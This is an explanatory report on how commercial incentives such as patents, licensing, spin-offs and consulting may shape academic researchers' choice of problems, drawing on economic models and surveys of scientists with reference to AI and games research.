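# How patents, spin-offs and consulting affect the choice of research problems in AI and games research

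## How researchers earn from their work, and what that might change

University researchers draw a salary and publish most of their discoveries without charging for them. Some also earn money from their research by patenting or licensing an invention, founding a company based on it (a spin-off), or consulting for firms. Economists and sociologists of science have argued since the 1980s about how these commercial incentives affect research, and in particular whether they change which problems researchers choose.

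The question arises in both AI and games research, which have large related industries. In games research, computer scientists use games such as chess, Go and video games to test AI, while other researchers, many of them in design, psychology and the social sciences, study how people make and play games. Most of the good statistics come from other fields. Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2006), in *The Impact of Academic Patenting*, followed the careers of life scientists because biomedicine accounts for most university patenting and licensing, and other economists have made the same choice. The rules on ownership and income give some reason for caution in applying their findings to people who write software.

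### Four routes to income

In the United States those rules start from the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 35* (2011), which lets a university keep title to inventions from federally funded research. In return the university must report the invention to the funding agency, decide within two years whether it wants title, apply for a patent, share royalties with the inventor, and spend what is left after expenses on research or education. The government keeps a free and permanent licence for its own use. The Act does not fix the inventor's share. Universities have mostly extended the same arrangement to research that the government did not pay for. *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale* (Jensen and Thursby, 1999) reports a survey of 62 American universities in which all but one claimed ownership of patentable inventions, whoever the sponsor was. Other countries have had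 different rules, and in Norway professors owned their inventions until 2003.

**Patenting.** A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for 20 years. A researcher first reports the invention to the university's technology transfer office, whose staff judge its commercial prospects and often decide not to apply for a patent. Azoulay and colleagues cite an average of 78 reports per office in 2003 and only 40 new applications. Under Stanford's *Inventions, Patents, and Licensing*, a typical policy, the university takes title to anything potentially patentable that its staff and graduate students invent in the course of their duties or with more than incidental use of its resources. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* page of Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing, even an idea that came to someone in the shower can fall under the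 rule if it relates to their university work.

A US patent application costs $30,000 to $45,000, which the university pays unless a licensee later reimburses it. The patent usually takes two to five years to be granted. The researcher has little work to do beyond filling in a disclosure form, having some conversations and reading the attorney's draft carefully. Having to delay publication is a greater burden. Stanford OTL will not file on anything the inventor has already published, and it counts a thesis as published even under embargo, so a researcher who wants a patent has to hold back papers and talks until the application is filed. Stanford inventors may also put an invention in the public domain if their funding agreements allow it.

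**Licensing.** A university earns money from a patent by licensing it, which means letting a company use the invention in exchange for fees, royalties or shares. Suppose a licence brings Stanford $1 million, and the university has $40,000 in unreimbursed patent costs. Under the split that Stanford has applied to licences since November 2023, the licensing office first takes 15 percent, or $150,000, for its overheads, and then deducts the $40,000. The inventor gets a third of the remaining $810,000, or $270,000. The inventor's department and school and the university's research office divide the rest. Other universities give inventors a larger share. The University of Maryland's *Royalty Distribution Policy* (2021) gives creators half of net revenue, and Jensen and Thursby found an average entitlement of 40 percent.

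Few inventors earn that much. Companies licensed fewer than half of the inventions in the Jensen and Thursby survey, and each university's top five brought in 78 percent of its gross licence revenue. At Stanford, 655 inventions earned income in the 2014 financial year, but only 40 earned more than $100,000 and six more than $1 million, according to Stanford OTL's *OTL overview*. A researcher who chose problems for the royalties would be unlikely to earn much from them, though the small chance of a large payout may still attract some.

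Finding a licensee takes months or years, and often the office never finds one. The researcher's work also continues after the licence is signed. Only 12 percent of the licensed inventions in the survey were ready for commercial use, nearly half were a proof of concept with no prototype, and licensing officers thought that 71 percent needed further work by the inventor to succeed. Jensen and Thursby argue that licences include royalties or shares for this reason, because an inventor who has already received a lump sum has no financial reason to carry on. *The Disclosure and Licensing*, a later paper that Jensen and Thursby wrote with Jerry Thursby, reports that directors of technology transfer offices believe some of the best inventions never reach them, because the most productive scientists do not want to spend time on the further work.

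Software, by contrast, can earn licence income without a patent. Most of the inventions that were ready for use when licensed were software or laboratory reagents, and many of these were licensed for a fixed fee. In addition, 48 percent of the survey's respondents said that inventors at their university kept title to copyrighted material. A computer scientist may therefore face a shorter wait and less follow-up work than a biologist, and at some universities may own the code. The survey covers 1991 to 1995, so the percentages are old, but the contrast between software and molecules remains.

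**Founding a spin-off.** A company that a researcher founds on a university invention must license it from the university like any other company, because founding the company doesn't make the researcher the invention's owner. At Stanford, the inventor may not negotiate for the company, since nobody at the university can represent both sides. Start-ups have little cash, so they often pay partly in shares. Stanford OTL typically took 5 percent of the company or less and, after a 15 percent deduction, passed a third of the remainder to the inventors, or about 1.4 percent of the company at most. The other 95 percent or more goes to founders, investors and staff. A researcher can therefore hold far more as a founder than as an inventor, and the founder's stake is what makes their finances depend on the value of one particular company.

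Work for a company can take up any amount of a professor's time, so universities limit the roles professors may hold. Stanford's *Consulting and Other Outside Professional Activities* allows a full-time professor to be a company's "Chief Scientific Advisor" but not to manage it, even on sabbatical. A professor who wants to run the company has to give up the full-time post.

Academic consulting ranges from a quick expert opinion to a long collaboration, according to *From Dark Alleys to University Light* by Katrin Heucher, Rouven Kanitz and Hannes Leroy in the Journal of Management Studies. The client pays the researcher directly, and the university normally takes no cut. Washington University in St. Louis is concerned only with the time researchers spend consulting, not the amount they earn. The consulting contract determines who owns the results, but the university keeps its claim to anything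 that grew out of university duties or resources.

Universities usually limit professors' consulting to about a day a week, as Washington University has done since the 1940s. Stanford allows 13 days in each academic quarter. UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual* sets a limit of 39 days for the academic year. The University of Colorado Boulder allows about 40 days in nine months, but counts twelve hours as a day. At Stanford and Santa Cruz, the limits don't apply in the summer to professors who draw no university pay then.

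Stanford's other conditions apply more directly to research. A professor who consults may not involve students or university laboratories, accept terms that restrict publication of university work, or extend a Stanford project into the consultancy so that the client sees the results early. If professors follow these rules, a client cannot simply buy part of their research programme, and consulting could change it only indirectly, through what they learn about the client's problems. Stanford justifies consulting as a form of continuing education for its faculty. Heucher, Kanitz and Leroy observe that consulting earns little credit in academic careers and that some researchers keep quiet about it.

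All of these arrangements can create a conflict of interest, a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, could bias a researcher's professional judgement. Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of environmental policy at Tufts University, pointed out in *Science for sale*, a Tufts Journal article on his 2003 book *Science in the Private Interest*, that nobody would accept a judge who sent convicts to a private prison in which he held shares. The judge would have a conflict of interest even if the sentence were correct. A conflict of interest is also distinct from a change of research topic. A scientist can move to a commercially promising topic and report on it honestly, or stay on the same topic and shade the results to suit a sponsor.

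### What the money might change

Stanford warns in its patent policy that patents and personal financial interests should not unduly influence the direction of research. Commerce might alter the rate of publication, the direction of research (which questions the papers address) and its ambition (how risky, novel or fundamental those questions are). Arguments about academic commerce often fail to separate these effects. Time spent with lawyers and investors leaves less time for papers, though industrial money can also pay for more assistants. After founding a company, a professor could publish more, on topics closer to the company's market, and those topics could be either more or less ambitious than before. Evidence that commerce leaves output unharmed is the easiest kind to collect, but it does not show whether direction or ambition has changed.

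Ambition is the hardest to measure. Some studies use risk, the chance that a project will yield nothing. Others use exploration, meaning work in a field or topic that is new to the researcher, which shows up in publication records. Still others classify research as basic or applied, according to whether it aims at understanding or at use. These measures can disagree about a single decision. Suppose a computer scientist who has spent fifteen years on the mathematics of search in board games accepts a commission to build computer-controlled opponents for a racing game. She has become more ambitious in terms of exploration, because the topic is new to her, but less ambitious on the basic-applied scale, because the work is applied. If known methods are enough, she has also taken on less risk. All three results would be reversed if she had instead worked on a famous open conjecture in her own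 speciality.

### Two positions

*Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David (1985), supplied the theory behind worries about commercial rewards. It distinguishes scientists, who add to a stock of public knowledge, from technologists, who pursue the income that private parties can draw from discoveries. The two communities differ in how they are rewarded rather than in subject or method, a point that Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) develop at length in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*. Scientists get credit for publishing a finding first, and other scientists decide how much it is worth, whereas technologists' reward depends on controlling the result through a patent or secrecy.

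David (2003) argues in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* that because peers give out the credit, researchers lean towards questions whose answers will help other researchers, and away from those that would mainly help someone design a product. It follows that a scientist who comes to depend on commercial income can be expected to drift towards product questions and become slower to share the answers. Critics call this shift away from problems chosen on scientific grounds "skewing".

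David regards open science and commercial research as complementary systems, and asks governments to keep them in balance by funding open science and limiting private claims to knowledge. Barba Navaretti and colleagues were more alarmed, and thought that science as a separate institution was in danger because governments had begun to see knowledge chiefly as productive capital. Dasgupta and David's best-known article, from 1994, makes a narrower argument. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Toward a new economics of science*, the article argues that the incentives of science work well but are delicately balanced, and that even a modest push to transfer results to industry could do unintended harm.

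Krimsky goes further than the economists. In a passage quoted by the Tufts Journal, he writes that commercialisation means "secrecy has replaced openness", and he expects it will eventually leave no scientists free to work in the public interest. He thinks researchers should disclose their financial interests, but that disclosure cannot be enough, because scientists who have all declared their shares are still not disinterested. He proposes separating the sectors. Much of his evidence concerns medicine and drug testing, where a company can own the data and decide what is published, and few parts of AI or games research work quite like that.

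In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), by contrast, the political scientist Donald Stokes objected to the single scale that runs from basic to applied research. He replaced it with two separate questions, whether the research aims at fundamental understanding and whether it has a use in view. The physicist Niels Bohr sought only understanding, Thomas Edison sought only use, and Louis Pasteur, whose quadrant gives the book its title, sought both. Klahr (2019) points out in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur’s Quadrant* that Stokes did not rank this quadrant above the others, as is commonly assumed, and that he described research moving among them in several directions over time. If Stokes is right, a commercially useful problem need not be shallow, but his scheme leaves open whether researchers who choose problems for the money will choose ones that are also deep.

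Azoulay and colleagues give reasons to expect a good outcome. A company can hardly judge an early-stage invention on its merits, so it relies on the inventor's scientific reputation, and a researcher who wants to sell inventions therefore has a reason to keep publishing good papers. Contacts in industry suggest new questions and can bring money for staff and access to equipment that a university could not afford. Often the same work produces both a patent and a paper, in which case the patent takes little away from the science. In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern found that firms which let their scientists take part in open science paid them less, which suggests that many scientists value the research enough to give up income for it.

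The two camps disagree less than one might expect about how commercial work affects the direction of research. Azoulay and colleagues themselves imagine a department of "purists", who choose topics on scientific merit alone, and "commercialists", who do the same but also give part of their time to patentable questions. They predict that a purist who becomes a commercialist will take up some new and more commercial topics, and their career data later pointed to a moderate shift of that kind. The camps still disagree about whether this shift harms science. That depends on whether other researchers can build on the commercial work as readily as on the work it displaced, which counts of patents or industrial co-authors don't measure.

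### Telling cause from selection

Even a shift in research problems is hard to establish, because researchers choose whether to patent, found companies or consult. Those who do may already have differed from their colleagues, a problem known as selection. Among the life scientists Azoulay and colleagues studied, already accomplished scientists were more likely to patent. Scientists who patented also tended to publish more than usual in the year before their first application, so comparing each scientist's work before and after the patent can mislead too.

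To correct for this, the study used inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to people whose decision to patent or not was unlikely for someone like them. In a hypothetical group of 200 researchers, half already work close to industry. Of these 100, 80 take out a patent; of the other 100, only 20 do. Over the next few years, each researcher close to industry writes six papers of industrial interest and each of the others writes one, whether or not they patent. The patenters then average five such papers and the rest average two, so simply comparing the averages would wrongly suggest that patenting added three.

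The method then weights each person by one divided by the probability of their actual choice, to patent or not. A patenter close to industry had a probability of 0.8 and counts as 1.25 people, while a patenter far from industry had a probability of 0.2 and counts as five. The 80 patenters close to industry and the 20 far from it therefore each count as 100 people, and the same happens among the researchers without patents. Both weighted groups average 3.5 papers, so the spurious effect disappears.

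For a real career, the weight is 1 divided by the product of the probabilities for each year. A scientist who did not patent in two years when the chance of not patenting was 0.9, and then patented in a year when the chance of patenting was 0.2, gets a weight of 1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2), or about 6.2. Over a long career, such weights can become so large that a few people dominate the result, so Azoulay and colleagues use a "stabilised" version that keeps them smaller. The yearly calculation has an advantage over holding recent publications constant in a regression, which would hide part of the effect under study if past patents had affected those publications.

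The method can correct only for factors that somebody has recorded, and no test can show that the record is complete. In the example, 100 of the 200 researchers patented. If nobody had recorded who worked close to industry, each researcher's probability of patenting would have been 0.5 and each weight 2, and the false gap of three papers would not have changed.

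## What economic models predict about the choice of problems

An economic model avoids the problem of selection because it can change a single researcher's reward, hold everything else fixed, and predict what she would do. The prediction holds only under the model's assumptions, so it matters which assumption produces which prediction. In *Scientific and Commercial Incentives in R&D*, Banal-Estañol and Macho-Stadler (2010) found that a share of commercial income can lead the researcher in their model to choose riskier problems, which are in one sense more ambitious. Anyone worried about skewing would expect the opposite, that money would draw her towards safe, applied work.

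### The next idea or the last one

The model divides a career into periods of equal length. In each period the researcher either does research to find a new idea or develops her last one. If she does research, she ends the period with an idea whose quality q is a random draw between 0 and Q, the best possible quality. F(x) is the probability that q is at most x. She publishes the idea and receives a scientific reward of αq, where α measures how much she values quality in a publication, whether for the pleasure of solving the puzzle, her colleagues' recognition or the grants that follow.

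In the next period she can start a new project or develop the idea she has just had. Development covers anything that turns a result into money, such as patenting it and finding a licensee, working on a spin-off, or consulting. The commercial value of a developed idea is μq − A, where μ measures how readily quality turns into money in her discipline, and A is the cost of making a product or the difficulty of finding a licensee. She receives a share s of that value, or s(μq − A).

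The share s can represent an inventor's royalties, a founder's stake or what remains of a consulting fee after the university takes its cut. *Commercial Incentives in R&D* (Banal-Estañol and Macho-Stadler, 2010), another version of the paper, reports that Karl Compton, president of MIT from 1930 to 1948, taxed his professors' consulting income at 50 percent, which corresponds to an s of 0.5. He did so because he feared for the institute's reputation and research.

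Developing an idea takes the researcher a whole period, in which she has no new ideas. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures her patience. If δ is 0.9, a reward that arrives one period later is worth 90 percent as much to her.

Her best policy is to develop every idea above a certain quality, q°, and drop the rest. With q̄ for the average quality of an idea, the cut-off satisfies

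s(μq° − A) = αq̄ + δsμ ∫ (x − q°) dF(x),

where the integral runs from q° to Q. The left side is what she earns by developing an idea that is only just good enough. The right side is what she gives up by doing no research for a period. She loses the scientific reward of an average idea, and she also loses the chance of finding a better idea to develop. If αq̄ is at least as large as s(μQ − A), the payment for the best idea possible, she never develops anything.

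Suppose every quality between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and that μ = 1, A = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and α = 0.2. A period of research brings an average scientific reward of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. With a share of 10 percent, even a perfect idea would pay only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the researcher develops nothing. With 30 percent, she develops ideas above about 0.53. An idea of that quality pays 0.3 × 0.43, or about 0.13, which equals the 0.10 of lost scientific reward plus about 0.03 for the lost chance of finding a better idea. A share of 50 percent lowers the cut-off to about 0.44, so she develops 56 percent of her ideas instead of 47 percent and spends about 36 percent of her periods on development instead of 32 percent.

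So a bigger share takes time away from research. A scientist also develops more ideas if her field is more applicable, if development takes less work or if she cares less about publications. Software tends to need less follow-up work than a biological invention, so its A is probably lower. If so, the model predicts that computer scientists will develop more of their ideas than biologists with the same share. One can also read δ as the rate at which ideas arrive. A prolific scientist then loses more by stopping to develop one, which would explain the inventions that technology transfer directors believe they never see.

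### Why a share of the income can favour risk

The researcher now chooses between a safe project, which always yields an idea of quality 0.5, and a risky one, which yields an idea of quality 0 or 1 with equal odds. If she receives only the scientific reward, she values both equally, at 0.10 a period, because their average quality is the same.

With a 30 percent share, the researcher chooses the risky project. On the safe project every idea is worth developing, so she alternates between a period of research worth 0.10 and a period of development worth 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. After discounting, this is equivalent to a steady 0.109 a period. On the risky project half of her ideas are worthless, and she drops those and starts new research at once. The other half are worth 0.27 each to develop, which makes the project equivalent to a steady 0.153 a period.

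The difference arises because she can abandon failures. She never spends a period developing a bad idea, and she earns more from a good idea the better it is. Her total reward therefore rises slowly with the quality of the idea up to the cut-off, where she publishes and moves on, and faster beyond it, where she also earns money. Economists call such a payoff convex. Anyone with a convex payoff gains more from a good surprise than she loses from an equally large bad one, so she prefers a wider spread of results. Banal-Estañol and Macho-Stadler prove this for any two projects with the same average and the same range of possible qualities, provided that the share is large enough for her to develop anything.

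In the example, she would even accept a project that is worse on average than the safe one. A project that yields a perfect idea one time in three, and otherwise nothing, is worth about 0.114 per period to her, more than the safe project. If she received only the scientific reward, it would be worth only 0.067.

This is the best theoretical argument that a commercial incentive can raise ambition, if ambition means risk. The paper also suggests that commerce may encourage basic research, based on the economist Richard Nelson's 1959 argument that results become less certain as research becomes more basic. That suggestion is less secure, since a basic problem need not be risky.

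The proof also covers only the introduction of a commercial reward where there was none. It does not establish whether an increase from 30 to 50 percent would make researchers bolder still. In a three-period version of the model, that depends on when the extra money arrives, and the authors could not settle the general case.

They suggest testing whether the quality of publications, measured for example by citations, varies more widely in departments with larger commercial rewards, as it should if those rewards encourage risk. Their own evidence is indirect. Between 1991 and 2000, disclosures of university inventions rose by 84 percent and licences by 161 percent, but royalty revenue rose by 520 percent, which they read as a sign that the inventions that reached the market had become more valuable. A few very successful drugs could have produced the same figures even if no one had changed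 projects.

### The pull towards applied work

Projects differ in more than risk. Applied results are often easier to turn into products, and other scientists may admire them less, so an applied project has a lower A and a lower α in the model than a basic one. If the two are otherwise alike, a larger share tilts the researcher's choice towards the applied project and leads her to spend more time on development. The same model therefore predicts the skewing that critics fear.

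The two effects can work against each other. The table extends the example to an applied project with slightly less scientific appeal and to three versions of a basic project. Values are again per period, with δ = 0.9 and μ = 1.

| Project | Value from scientific reward alone | Value with a 30 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied, always yields 0.5 (α = 0.18, A = 0.1) | 0.090 | 0.104 |
| Basic, always yields 0.5 (α = 0.2, A = 0.4) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
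| Basic, yields 0 or 1 (α = 0.2, A = 0.4) | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| Basic, yields 0 or 1, hard to develop (α = 0.2, A = 0.7) | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Without commercial income, the researcher prefers any of the basic projects to the applied one. With it, she chooses the applied project over the safe basic one, because developing a basic idea of quality 0.5 would pay her only 0.03. If the basic project is risky, she stays with it, because it could produce a perfect idea, which would pay her 0.18 to develop. But if development costs rise to 0.7, even a perfect idea isn't worth developing, and she chooses the applied project again.

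The net effect therefore depends on how much harder it is to sell a fundamental advance than a routine one, which in AI probably varies by topic. A company may need little more than code to use a much better method for training a model, whereas a theorem about why training works may be far from any product. Under the economic model, the same royalty share could encourage researchers to attempt bold work on training methods and draw them away from theory.

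### How much depends on the assumptions

In the basic model, a scientifically better idea is also commercially better. The paper gives two cases from biology where this failed. Researchers at Genentech synthesised human insulin by a method of little scientific interest, and it was a great commercial success. A Harvard group tried more novel methods and found the commercial result harder to reach. In the second case, Peter Doherty and Rolf Zinkernagel won the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering how the immune system recognises infected cells, but nobody had made money from the discovery.

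When commercial value can vary separately from scientific quality in the model, commercial reward still favours projects of uncertain quality. It also favours projects of uncertain commercial value, where the link with ambition is weaker. A games researcher who uses familiar techniques in a product that might become a hit is taking a commercial risk, but the scientific question may be ordinary.

The basic model lets the researcher publish an idea before developing it. *Financial Incentives in Academia* (Banal-Estañol and Macho-Stadler, 2007) also considers the case where she must finish development before publishing. She then develops fewer ideas and still prefers the risky project, though less strongly. In the numerical example, the payoff from the risky project falls from 0.153 to 0.146 and that from the safe one from 0.109 to 0.104, so the delay has little effect. It would matter much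 more if a rival published first and she lost all the scientific credit. Developing her best ideas would then give her about 0.084 a period, against 0.10 for publishing everything and developing nothing, so the commercial reward would not affect her choice of project.

The model does not include rivals. If many researchers respond to the same reward by choosing the same risky project, each takes a risk, but the field may cover fewer questions. The paper leaves open whether that would be harmful, since several attempts at one hard problem also make a solution more likely.

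The model's most doubtful assumption, at least for young researchers, is that the researcher cares only about her average reward and keeps her job however many projects fail. On the risky project she has a one-in-eight chance of three worthless ideas in a row, which could end the career of someone without tenure. The 2007 paper acknowledges that a researcher who dislikes risk may turn to safer or more applied projects.

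The model has no investors either, but one can use it to reason about a deadline they might set. Suppose that a founder has money for one period of research and one of development. The safe project will pay her 0.12 from development, and the risky one 0.27 or nothing, an average of 0.135. The risky project still pays more on average, but its lead is much smaller than before because she can no longer drop a failure and try again. If failure also reduces her payoff by more than 0.03, through a lost company or a damaged reputation, she does better with the safe project. Investors who tolerate several failures would restore the original result.

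A similar argument applies to consulting. The paper counts it as a form of development, which makes sense if the client pays more for better ideas. A consultant who charges a fixed hourly fee earns the same whatever the quality of her last idea. Her payoff has no steep section, so the fee gives her no reason to take risks in her research. Consulting then only takes time away from research, and if it pays better, she will consult for as many days as the university allows. The prediction changes if clients choose consultants by reputation, because an outstanding result could then raise the fee.

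### Whether the time comes out of research

In all of these examples, time spent on development is lost to research. In the model of Thursby, Thursby and Gupta-Mukherjee (2007), *Are there real effects of licensing on academic research?*, that time can also come from leisure. A professor has a fixed teaching load and divides the rest of her time among basic research, applied research and leisure over a career of 30 periods. She enjoys research, and her salary rises with her stock of still-relevant publications. Licensing adds income from applied work. The equations were too complex to solve directly, so the authors simulated careers with many combinations of parameters, with and without licensing, and compared the averages.

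Licensing raised the ratio of applied to basic research and reduced leisure in every version of the model. If the applied work was pure development and produced nothing publishable, the professor's research output was lower for most of her career. If applied and basic research made each other more productive, applied work overtook basic work after the fifth period, but she did more of both than she would have without licensing, and her research output rose. Her output did not fall even when the two kinds of research were substitutes, as long as the applied work could be published.

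The applied share of a professor's research can therefore rise even while the amount of basic research grows. A study that reports only the share would suggest harm to basic research, and one that reports only the number of basic papers would miss the shift towards applied problems.

An extended version of the model added a tenure decision in the seventh period, with basic research raising the chance of tenure and applied research lowering it. Where the two kinds of research support each other, the size of the inventor's share affected research output once tenure was included. When the share was below half and licences were relatively hard to produce, output was higher for most of the career than without licensing. When the share was half or more and licences were easy to produce, output was lowest, because the young professor had neglected basic research and had less knowledge to build on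 later. Stanford's one-third share would fall in the low-share group and Maryland's half in the high-share group, although the groups also differed in how easily licences were produced.

The hopeful results depend on the professor having leisure to give up. Someone who already works every evening would have to take the time from research or teaching. The model also contains no uncertainty, so it predicts the direction of research but not how risky it is. Thursby and colleagues point out that the model extends easily to consulting. Consulting that adds nothing to research corresponds to the pure development version, and consulting that suggests new research questions corresponds to the version in which the two kinds of work support each other.

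### Paying for what can be measured

A university that sets its inventors' share also has to decide how much commercial work it wants. Banal-Estañol and Macho-Stadler calculate the best share for different employers, without considering the choice of projects. In their example, an organisation that gives publications at least four times the weight of commercial revenue should set the share so low that its researchers develop nothing. However, they assume that the organisation can reward research quality directly, and universities often cannot judge quality for years.

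In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied employers who can measure some parts of a job better than others. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but reveal little about curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher who responds to the bonus will spend more time on basic skills and less on the other two.

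Suppose that an employer can measure the first of two tasks perfectly and the second not at all. The best bonus for each unit of effort on the first task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much harder extra effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the second task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks don't interfere, C₁₂ is zero and the bonus should equal B₁. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half and B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the bonus should fall to 0.5. If B₂, the value of the unmeasured task, is 2 instead, there should be no bonus.

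A stronger result can be proved for workers who can move their attention freely between the tasks. If the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed salary. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which seems true of most academics.

Universities measure licence income but largely do not measure the depth of a research programme. If the two compete for a professor's attention, royalties will draw her towards work that earns licence income. But C₁₂ can also be negative, when work on one task makes the other easier, and the bonus should then be larger. The disagreement with Banal-Estañol and Macho-Stadler is about the sign of C₁₂. They assume that one idea supplies both the paper and the product, so rewarding commercial quality also rewards scientific quality. When that is true, as it may be for a new algorithm that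 companies want to use, the multitask model gives little reason to worry that royalties will distract from research. There is more reason to worry when the profitable work is maintaining software or adapting it to a client.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to outside work. An employer who can't measure and reward the main job well should restrict other activities more tightly, and should sometimes ban a valuable activity because it would absorb too much attention. This could explain why universities limit academic consulting. The employer in their model can only allow or forbid an activity, however, while universities limit the number of days, so they can permit useful consulting without letting it displace the main job.

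### Who chooses the project

The professor in these models chooses her own research problems, even if money influences her. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) considers what happens when an idea moves to a company and somebody else decides what to work on.

In one economic model, an idea must pass through several stages before it becomes a product. At each stage, a scientist may prefer the practical work that would move it forward or some other question. A university lets her choose, while a company can order her to do the practical work but has to pay her more for the loss of freedom. The company is the better place for a stage if the chance of success, multiplied by the value of reaching the next stage, is greater than the amount of money that would compensate her for doing work she likes less. That value grows as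 the product gets closer, so universities should handle the early stages and companies the later ones.

In one example, a product worth 100 takes eight stages to develop. The best arrangement is for universities to carry out the first three stages, which gives a 7.8 percent chance of reaching the product. If a company takes over as soon as any company is willing to pay for the idea, it does so after the first stage, and the chance falls to 4.4 percent. At the second stage the company can afford only about two scientists, who have a 20 percent chance of success, compared with 50 percent in a university. The example exaggerates the difference because it sets academic wages at zero, which lets the university employ as many scientists as it likes.

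Early transfer has another drawback if the scientists' other questions sometimes open new lines of research. A company will drop those lines when they are too far from a sale to cover the scientists' wages. Aghion and colleagues therefore predict that an idea will lead to a narrower range of further ideas in a company than in a university. They cite suggestive evidence from a study by Steven Kaplan, Berk Sensoy and Per Strömberg of 49 companies backed by venture capital, most of them in biotechnology or in software and information technology. Only one changed its core business between its first business plan and three years after it went public. But the study covered only companies successful enough to go public, and a company can keep to one line of business while its researchers explore many questions.

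Software may need fewer stages than a drug, in which case the model would favour an earlier move to a company. The earlier models better describe a professor who licenses an invention and stays in her laboratory, because she still chooses her own problems. When the invention goes into a spin-off, the company's managers decide what happens to that line of work, and a full-time professor at Stanford can't be one of them.

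Some companies also give their scientists part of this freedom. The paper mentions 3M and Google, which let certain employees spend a day a week on their own research. In an extension of the model, managers can direct a scientist only if they make the effort to understand her project, and they have more reason to do so as the project gets closer to a product. The model therefore predicts that a scientist in such a company will have less say over her work as it nears the market, and higher pay to compensate.

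## What researchers say in surveys and interviews

The economic models assume that researchers think about commercial income when they choose problems. Blumenthal, Campbell and Causino surveyed life scientists by mail at the 50 American universities with the most research funding from the National Institutes of Health, and published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1996. Of 3,169 eligible scientists, 2,052 (65 percent) replied. Among those with research funding from industry, 35 percent said they had taken commercial considerations into account when choosing topics, compared with 14 percent of those without it.

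Only 28 percent of the respondents had industry funding, so each of these percentages represents about 200 people. About half of the scientists who had considered commercial prospects had no industrial sponsor. Those without one may have been thinking of a patent, a company of their own or a sponsor they hoped to find. According to American Medical News (2009), a follow-up survey found that among life scientists without industry support, the share who had applied for patents rose from 35 percent in 1995 to 43 percent in 2006. Among those with industry support, it stayed at about 57 percent.

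Scientists with commercial interests may be the ones who seek industry funding, so the gap between 35 and 14 percent doesn't measure the effect of that funding. Glenna, Welsh and colleagues (2011), in *Commercial science, scientists’ values, and university biotechnology research agendas*, surveyed 912 plant and animal biotechnology scientists at 60 research universities. They concluded that scientists' values affect how much industry funding they receive and how proprietary their research is. If so, some of the 35 percent would have considered commerce even without a sponsor. But years of working with companies could also change a scientist's values, and it is hard to tell from a single survey which came first.

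### How much weight commerce carries

Commercial reasons look less important when researchers rate them alongside other reasons. *Patents, Material Transfers and Access to Research Inputs in Biomedical Research* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2005) reports on a questionnaire sent to 1,125 biomedical researchers in universities, hospitals, government laboratories and non-profit institutes, of whom 414 replied. The respondents rated reasons for choosing their projects from 1, "not at all important", to 5, "very important". They also rated their reasons for rejecting the last major project they had seriously considered but not pursued. The table gives the percentage who rated each reason 4 or 5.

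| Reason for choosing projects | Percent | Reason for not pursuing a project | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific importance | 97 | Lack of funding | 62 |
| Interest | 95 | Too busy | 60 |
| Feasibility | 88 | Not feasible | 46 |
| Access to funding | 80 | Not scientifically important | 40 |
| Commercial potential | 8 | Not interesting | 35 |
| Patentability of the results | 7 | Too many groups on similar projects | 29 |
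| Number of patents on research inputs | 7 | Terms demanded for research inputs | 10 |
| | | Patents on research inputs | 3 |

The 8 percent for commercial potential is lower than the roughly 20 percent in Blumenthal and colleagues' two groups combined, but the surveys asked different questions. A scientist who gives commercial potential a 2 or a 3 has taken it into account, and so would be included in the earlier survey's 20 percent but not in this one's 8 percent. The samples also differed, and only 19 percent of the later one had industry funding. The two results could both be right if about a fifth of life scientists consider commercial potential and fewer than a tenth give it much weight.

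The figure was higher among the 37 academics working on drugs and other therapies, whose research is closer to commercial use. About 20 percent of them rated commercial potential as important, and a similar share rated patentability as important. That is only seven or eight people, but it suggests that the overall average is a poor guide to fields whose results companies can use quickly, which would include much of AI.

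An importance rating can also miss an influence that decides the choice. Suppose two problems interest a computer scientist equally, and a company offers to pay for a doctoral student to work on one of them. She chooses that one and can honestly rate interest at 5 and commercial potential at 1, although without the company she might have chosen the other. Conversely, a researcher may think about the market and then pick the topic she would have picked anyway. Surveys can record the reasons researchers are aware of, but researchers may not know what they would have done under other incentives. This may partly explain why few scientists say that patentability matters to them, while the career records that Azoulay and colleagues studied show a moderate shift towards commercial topics among scientists who patent.

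The longest series of answers comes from professors of agriculture and life sciences at the 52 main land-grant universities, American public institutions that have long worked with farmers and agricultural companies. *The enduring pursuit of public science at U.S. land-grant universities* (Barham, Foltz and Melo, 2021) compares surveys from 1989, 1995, 2005 and 2015 that used the same wording to ask what shaped the choice of research problems. On a scale of 1 to 5, enjoyment of the research averaged 4.46, scientific curiosity 4.14, importance to society 4.05, requests from clients 2.82 and marketability of the final product 2.33. Applied scientists gave client requests and marketability more weight than basic scientists did, but they still rated enjoyment and curiosity much higher.

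These scores hardly changed in 26 years, although universities invested heavily in technology transfer for much of that time. This is good evidence that these professors did not become more commercially minded over that period. It is weaker evidence that commerce never changed their priorities, since those may have shifted in the nine years between the Bayh-Dole Act and the first survey. The response rate also fell from 87 percent in 1989 to 34 percent in 2015, though there was no sign that discipline, rank or gender affected who replied to the last survey.

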